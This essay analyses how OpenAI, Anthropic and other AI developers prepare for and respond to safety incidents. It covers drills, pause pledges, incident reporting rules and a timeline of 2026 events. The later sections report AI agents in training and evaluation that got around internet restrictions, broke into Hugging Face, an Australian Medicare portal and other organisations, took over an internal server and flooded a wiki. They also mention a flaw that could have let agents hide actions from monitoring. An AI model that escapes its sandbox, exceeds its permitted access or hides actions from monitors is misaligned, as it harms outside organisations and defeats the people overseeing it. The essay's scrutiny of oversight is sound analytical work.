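People can fail at that next step even when the monitoring works. When a model in training got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert, which a reviewer acknowledged. Staff did not stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours later, after what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A drill in which the engineer on duty had to stop a run might have exposed this confusion beforehand.

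OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which it says can prevent a job from making further progress within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but someone still has to give that instruction.

It is unclear who would now organise a drill for OpenAI's leaders. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company broke up its Preparedness team soon after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for the move, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what they build. The change may well improve the testing of biological and cyber risks. It is less likely to help with a drill for the chief executive,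 because the organiser needs enough authority or independence to put the chief executive in a difficult position.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be as good as the safety cases used in other dangerous industries, which set out evidence and arguments about risk. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

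A safety case could become another fantasy document if nobody tests its assumptions. But if staff need an approved one to continue, work stops by default unless leaders decide to carry on. This could help in a company where the response people have learned best is to keep training.

OpenAI has also promised to be more open about incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework announced on 16 September 2026 for telling the public when models behave in unintended ways, even before the company has investigated. Researchers report such behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. An exercise could test those leaders with an invented incident that would be embarrassing to disclose.

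### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made a more specific promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, committed the company to write procedures for emergencies and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness". It gave three examples of what the company would prepare for. The last column of the table adds what might be lost by making the right decision.

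| Scenario | What the company might have to do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a level of ability that calls for stronger protection | Pause training | Idle computers, a later launch and ground lost to rivals |
| A security incident involves model weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model | Contain the breach and establish what the attackers took | Disruption, and embarrassment if the company admits a theft |
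| Users find a severe jailbreak, a way around a released model's safety rules | Fix it, or restrict access if nothing else works | Lost revenue and angry customers |

The first scenario is the closest either company came to promising to rehearse a costly decision. Even a simple tabletop exercise on pausing would force people to work out who gives the order, how to preserve a half-trained model and what to tell customers waiting for it. Anthropic also said it would prepare people inside the company for a possible pause. That preparation might make a real pause easier to order, much as the exercises in Manchester reportedly made it easier for the health service to rely on an unfinished plan.

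Anthropic did not say how often it would hold the exercises or who would take part. Under the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about deployment and safeguards, but neither had to attend, so engineers alone could have met the commitment by spending an hour talking through a scenario in which model weights were stolen.

About once a year, Anthropic was to commission an outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have confirmed that an exercise took place without having to judge whether it was difficult or whether the leaders chose well.

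A check on procedure can find faults like those Anthropic reported in its review of its first year under its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of model tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The admission is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. Few outsiders could have discovered the delay, so reporting it is a small sign of openness. But the admission did Anthropic very little harm, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would promptly disclose a serious failure.

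Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, adding Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its released models. The company's public summary of the new versions does not mention readiness exercises, so it is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic still promises to run them.

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company's leaders can therefore no longer pick a lenient reviewer on their own. But a reviewer could approve an accurate report without learning what the chief executive would do about the danger it describes.

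### The promise to pause

An exercise about pausing tests different things depending on whether a rule requires leaders to pause. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became about as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Leaders still had to judge whether the model was that capable, but then they mainly had to follow the rule.

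Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite gave the company more discretion. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which adds little commitment because any company is free to do that.

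The argument for the new approach is that a careful company that stops alone may let careless ones take the lead and make nobody safer. The argument is serious, but it means the pledge gives least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. The approach also makes the company's behaviour harder to predict, because observers now need to know what Anthropic's leaders would choose with a rival two months behind, as well as whether the company keeps its rules. An exercise could at least include that choice.

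OpenAI's written rule was firmer. In 2023, the company said it would develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. In the 2025 version, it said it would "halt further development" of any model that reached the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model would reach that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

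The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the release rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. If a company expects to revise a rule before it first applies, the rule is weak evidence of what the company will do.

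Leaders also have to decide whether the rule applies. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), outside experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy called for a pause. Under that policy, the advisory group assesses the evidence, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision. A useful exercise would therefore start before anyone has declared a model critical, with evidence that could support either conclusion, so that leaders practise the hardest decision instead of having the organisers make it for them.

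Other developers made similar promises in frameworks published in February 2025. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce, and Meta promised to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. Google DeepMind's framework provided for a response plan when tests suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability. xAI's draft included temporarily shutting down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Promising to take these steps in an emergency is different from promising to rehearse them.

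### What governments run and require

Governments have organised some exercises themselves. In June and September 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held tabletop exercises on security incidents involving AI, with specialists from government and industry. It used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about such incidents. The exercises tested plans for working together and, to a lesser extent, the staff who would carry them out, but they were not designed to test whether a chief executive would halt a training run.

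New laws mostly require documents and reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

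Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules. The framework doesn't describe any exercise of the incident response plan, which suggests that OpenAI did not think either set of rules required it to describe one.

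These rules test whether a plan exists, but the reporting duties may also produce better evidence about leaders than an exercise would. Each report should record when the company discovered an incident and when it told the authorities, at a time when disclosure had real drawbacks for the company. After several years, regulators could compare how quickly and fully companies reported. They would have to allow for incidents that a company never noticed or wrongly judged too minor to report, because a company that looks harder for trouble will have more to report.

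Illinois will add audits starting in 2028. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. Auditors who examine only the controls will be testing plans. As at a refinery, they would learn more about leaders from records of past decisions, including requests for a pause that leaders refused.

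### Who takes part and what it costs them

The promised and actual exercises can be compared by whether the real decision-makers take part, whether anything surprises them, and whether they have to give something up to make the right choice.

| Exercise or test | Real decision-makers | Surprise | Cost of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly drills (2023) | Not specified | Probably limited, since the scenarios were "foreseeable" | Business pressure, probably simulated |
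| OpenAI's continuous red-teaming (2025) | Not needed | Possible for safeguards and monitoring staff | None for leaders |
| OpenAI's replay of the July 2026 attack | None | None, since OpenAI knew the attack | None |
| Anthropic's readiness exercises (2025) | Not specified | Not specified, though the policy named three scenarios | Not specified |
| US government tabletops (2024) | Mainly specialists | Limited, since participants knew they were in an exercise | None |

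None of these clearly meets all three conditions. The exercises that the two companies promised might have met them if run in a demanding way, but neither company committed to that. The written promises are weak evidence of how the companies' leaders would act, because any company can easily promise an unspecified exercise, whether or not its leaders would stop a model when it mattered.

The unannounced test described earlier, in which a chief executive receives a false but believable safety warning, could go further at an AI developer than at a refinery. Staff can usually save a model partway through training and resume from the saved copy, so a short pause does little lasting damage. If the chief executive ordered a pause, staff could actually stop the training run, and the organisers would wait several hours before revealing the test.

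If the computers cost $4 million a day, a six-hour pause would waste $1 million. That is enough to make the decision real, but small for a company that spends billions on computing. The test would also show whether the order reached the right engineer and whether the run stopped.

The organisers would have to choose the run carefully, because stopping one that staff were using to fix a safety problem could do harm. The result would also be a better guide to short pauses than to cancelling a major release.

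## How AI companies' leaders acted in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing went beyond what the companies had allowed, and several entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies' leaders then had to make decisions with real consequences about what to stop, whom to tell and how soon.

These incidents are unusually useful evidence because the same leaders faced several real decisions within a few months, whereas the managers near Piper Alpha faced a real emergency on only one night. The evidence is seriously weakened, however, because most of the dates come from the companies themselves, which seldom say which executive made each decision.

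### What each company did, and when

The table's dates for the Hugging Face breach come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The dates for the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that an Australian minister released in November. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* covers the September incident, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause that followed.

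The sources for Anthropic are Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) and the company's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The source for Meta is ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

| Event | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | What it halted, and for how long |
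|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Of the breach on 16 July, from Hugging Face; of OpenAI's part on 21 July, from OpenAI | The evaluation from 20 July and the main model involved from 25 July (ends unknown); reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August |
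| OpenAI: breach of a Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from Australia's prime minister | No separate halt known |
| OpenAI: agent in training got around internet restrictions, 20 September | Exact time unknown | Unknown | By 27 September, from OpenAI | That model's training, permanently; other work on its most capable models, 11 days |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, from Anthropic | External cyber evaluations (length unclear) and higher-risk training environments (several weeks) |
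| Meta: no breach known, but a model delayed over safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | By 15 September, from Mark Zuckerberg | The model's release, length unknown |
| Google: no comparable incident known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the July breach. In May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the evaluations restart on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

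Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some warnings and failing to act on others. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that senior executives refused to stop anything. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' communications meant. OpenAI does not name whoever approved the restart.

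Stopping one evaluation takes little money or effort, so neither is likely to explain the advice of 27 June. The responders more likely mistook the alert for a familiar technical problem. If so, they failed to recognize that an incident was under way, and an exercise that began by announcing a breach would not have revealed that weakness.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it learned that its own agents were responsible for the breach, and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI therefore had little choice but to come forward. A secretive company would probably have done the same, so the disclosure is weak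 evidence of openness.

OpenAI volunteered some information that Hugging Face could not easily have found. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly.

### The August pause

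Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a much more expensive decision. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability.

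OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on products for customers continued. The delays to future models therefore did not stop the company from earning money from existing ones.

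Even so, the pause is better evidence about OpenAI's leaders than the July disclosure is. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but it had no way to tell whether OpenAI was still training models. OpenAI's leaders stopped training even though they could probably have continued for some time without outsiders finding out.

It is harder to judge how much of the pause the leaders chose freely. Right after the breach, OpenAI had cut many research systems off from the internet and stopped models from running code on them. Engineers then had to clear each type of work before it could restart, so some training may have stopped only because it had nowhere safe to run. The leaders also had a selfish reason for caution, since a second breach within weeks would have been a disaster for the company. Johnson & Johnson was in a similar position with Tylenol in 1982, when carrying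 on as before would also have been expensive.

### The delay in telling Australia

When OpenAI announced the pause, it already knew about another breach. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had entered a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August.

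OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that date and 83 days after the breach. The message described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing and said that the company had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI sent it to an agency address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

The government caused some of the delay after that. The prime minister's office heard about the breach only nine days after the e-mail arrived, and the documents show that staff worried OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by how long OpenAI had taken, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

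OpenAI then apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon told the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough".

Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, which sounds like a decision to wait. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact other technical people. That would explain why OpenAI wrote to a security inbox and not to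 a minister, and it suggests that the matter may not have reached senior executives.

Both explanations may be true, but neither establishes when Altman and Kwon learned of the breach. If they did not know about it in August, the delay is evidence about how bad news travels inside OpenAI, and much weaker evidence about what its leaders choose when they have the facts.

By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more. Altman said the company was prioritising cases by severity, and admitted that it had been slower than it would have liked. The Medicare data was not sensitive, so staff might reasonably have given it low priority. The dates when OpenAI notified the other organisations would show whether 29 days was typical or unusually slow.

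Telling Australia would have required almost no money or computing time, yet it took at least four weeks. OpenAI paused training, which was expensive, within a month of learning about the Hugging Face breach. If leaders simply became less willing to act well as the expense rose, the opposite should have happened.

Pausing and disclosing have different drawbacks, however. A company that pauses loses time but can present itself as responsible, while one that tells a foreign government about a break-in invites anger and possible legal trouble. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that this breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not disclosed it. An exercise that tested only whether OpenAI's leaders would stop a training run could have given them full marks in August without helping to predict how they would handle the Australian breach.

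Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. It had just reported another breach to the New South Wales state government within 48 hours. That is a great improvement, though it came when the Australian government was already angry and paying attention.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected staff to pause an activity if monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff stopped this run about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which was roughly two hours too late if the alert indicated a breach of that kind.

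The rule was new and the run had failed to stop automatically as expected. The delay occurred among the staff on duty.

Senior leaders then did more than the incident seemed to require. OpenAI called it "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, but paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also gave up training the model involved, although the training process had already penalised the behaviour correctly. OpenAI explained that this was the first such incident since it had strengthened its security, so the new defences had not worked as planned.

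The pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape and fixed the flaws they found. The company resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public had heard about the pause itself within about a week.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

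### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's breaches go back to April, so up to four months may have passed between the first one and the announcement on 30 July. The dated record doesn't show when the company discovered them. If Anthropic discovered them on 25 July, it disclosed them within a week and its main failure was in monitoring. If it knew in May, it kept quiet for longer than OpenAI did over Medicare.

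Evidence from Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, gives some support to the more charitable reading. Explaining why he believed Anthropic had no Australian cases, he told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models' activity after the Hugging Face breach. If the same review found the breaches that Anthropic announced on 30 July, the company found and disclosed them within about nine days of OpenAI's announcement. That connection is a guess, as Orr's evidence did not cover how Anthropic found them.

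Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations was probably less disruptive than stopping a main training run, though Anthropic would have learned less about its models' hacking abilities during the halt. The training pause is closer to OpenAI's in August. Anthropic published its account of both measures a month after disclosing the breaches. On 9 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, so discoveries continued after the evaluations stopped.

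Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay to its Muse model while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Delaying a model that is otherwise ready is a sacrifice, but a company can also present an ordinary postponement as one. An outsider can't tell which this was without knowing what Meta's staff had found or when the model had been due.

Google sent executives to the Sydney hearing, but no comparable incident at Google is known. This could mean that its models behaved better, that its security held, or that it has searched less thoroughly for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old records, and it has since extended that search to November 2025.

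### What earlier documents would have predicted

A careful reader in early 2026 could have forecast some of this conduct from the companies' published policies. The table compares a few such forecasts, and one from July, with what happened.

| Published beforehand | What a reader might have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on critical models (2025) | A halt once a model reached the critical level | A partial halt when a model might have reached it |
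| OpenAI's reading of its own rules (February 2026) | A narrow reading when safeguards were inconvenient | Stricter safeguards for Astra before the evidence was settled |
| Anthropic's revised policy (February 2026) | Less willingness to pause than before | Pauses in some training and testing |
| OpenAI's governance framework (May 2026) | A working system for detecting and reporting incidents | Missed warnings, then one prompt notice and one very late one |
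| OpenAI's statement on notifying service owners (28 July) | Prompt notice to other victims | At least 29 days before it told Services Australia |

OpenAI still had a written promise to halt in some circumstances, while Anthropic had weakened its own, yet both companies paused. The difference between their promises therefore did not correspond to a difference in whether they paused, though two companies are too few to prove much. OpenAI's August pause was consistent with its rule, but the company described it as time to meet higher standards, not as an application of the rule. Some work on Astra continued where it met the new security requirements.

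The February entry concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. Earlier sections argued that past decisions should predict conduct better than exercises do, but this decision would have misled anyone who used it to forecast the August pause. It is only one case, and a serious breach between the release and the pause may have changed the leaders' minds.

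OpenAI's record on disclosure was a better guide, but outsiders learned of it too late to use it. On 4 September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and traced them to OpenAI's agents. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's employees were best placed to know about the episode in the spring, and anyone who did might have doubted that Australia would get prompt notice.

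OpenAI's technical report contains little sign that rehearsal played any part in the company's July response. OpenAI describes a company-wide effort that reported regularly to executives, but does not say that anyone followed the incident response plan from its May framework. It mentions no exercise, either in that account or in its proposals for handling incidents better.

OpenAI intends to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves, and to clarify who can decide to pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. The Deepwater Horizon's crew discovered during the fire that authority on the rig was similarly unclear. A few hours spent rehearsing an alert like the one on 27 June might have exposed the problem at OpenAI, but would have been much less help in predicting that the company's leaders would stop training in August.

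### Publicity, regulators, money and staff

Prior publicity explains OpenAI's disclosures quite well. The company admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after the victim went public, and acknowledged the wiki episode a day after researchers made it public. It wrote to Services Australia less than a week after the wiki report, though the timing may be a coincidence, since staff were working through a long list of cases. However, OpenAI published the September training incident itself, and nobody outside the company seems to have discovered it first.

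Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading AI companies in August, and an announcement that training had stopped was bound to look good. But the company could have earned some of the same credit with much less sacrifice by promising new safeguards, and it went further than that twice in two months.

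Fear of regulators gives a company a strong reason to report a breach early if it expects the authorities to find it, but a reason to keep quiet if it thinks they never will. In Australia, the reason to keep quiet may have been stronger in August, but the reason to report was clearly stronger by October, when the government had a task force working on the case and was considering compulsory reporting. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. The September pause began around the time the prime minister's office first heard of the Medicare breach, so OpenAI's leaders may have expected trouble, though the failure of their new defences was reason enough to stop.

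Commercial interest fits nearly everything the companies did, but it is a poor explanation because it can fit opposite decisions. It can explain a pause, since another breach might drive customers away, but it could equally have explained a decision to keep training.

OpenAI's search through old records is harder to explain by self-interest. It costs more than $500,000 a day, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size, but it mostly turns up bad news about the company. OpenAI's leaders could have limited the search to the Hugging Face breach, and the Medicare breach might then have remained secret. They deserve some credit for looking, even though the company was slow to pass on what it found.

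Staff may also have pressed for the pauses, and engineers who had watched the July breach unfold had good reason to. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention such pressure, but companies rarely publish their internal arguments, so the omission is not evidence either way. An OpenAI post from the week of the Hugging Face disclosure shows that people at the company knew a new model often kept looking for ways out of its restricted environment when earlier models would have given up. Some of them may have asked for a halt before July. If leaders refused such a request, that would reveal more about how they acted than anything the company has announced.

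Australia's documents became public because a senator asked for them. They include OpenAI's e-mail and the messages officials exchanged after it arrived, which are enough to show how slowly the news moved through the government. To judge OpenAI's leaders the same way, an investigator would need the messages they sent one another between 12 August and 10 September.
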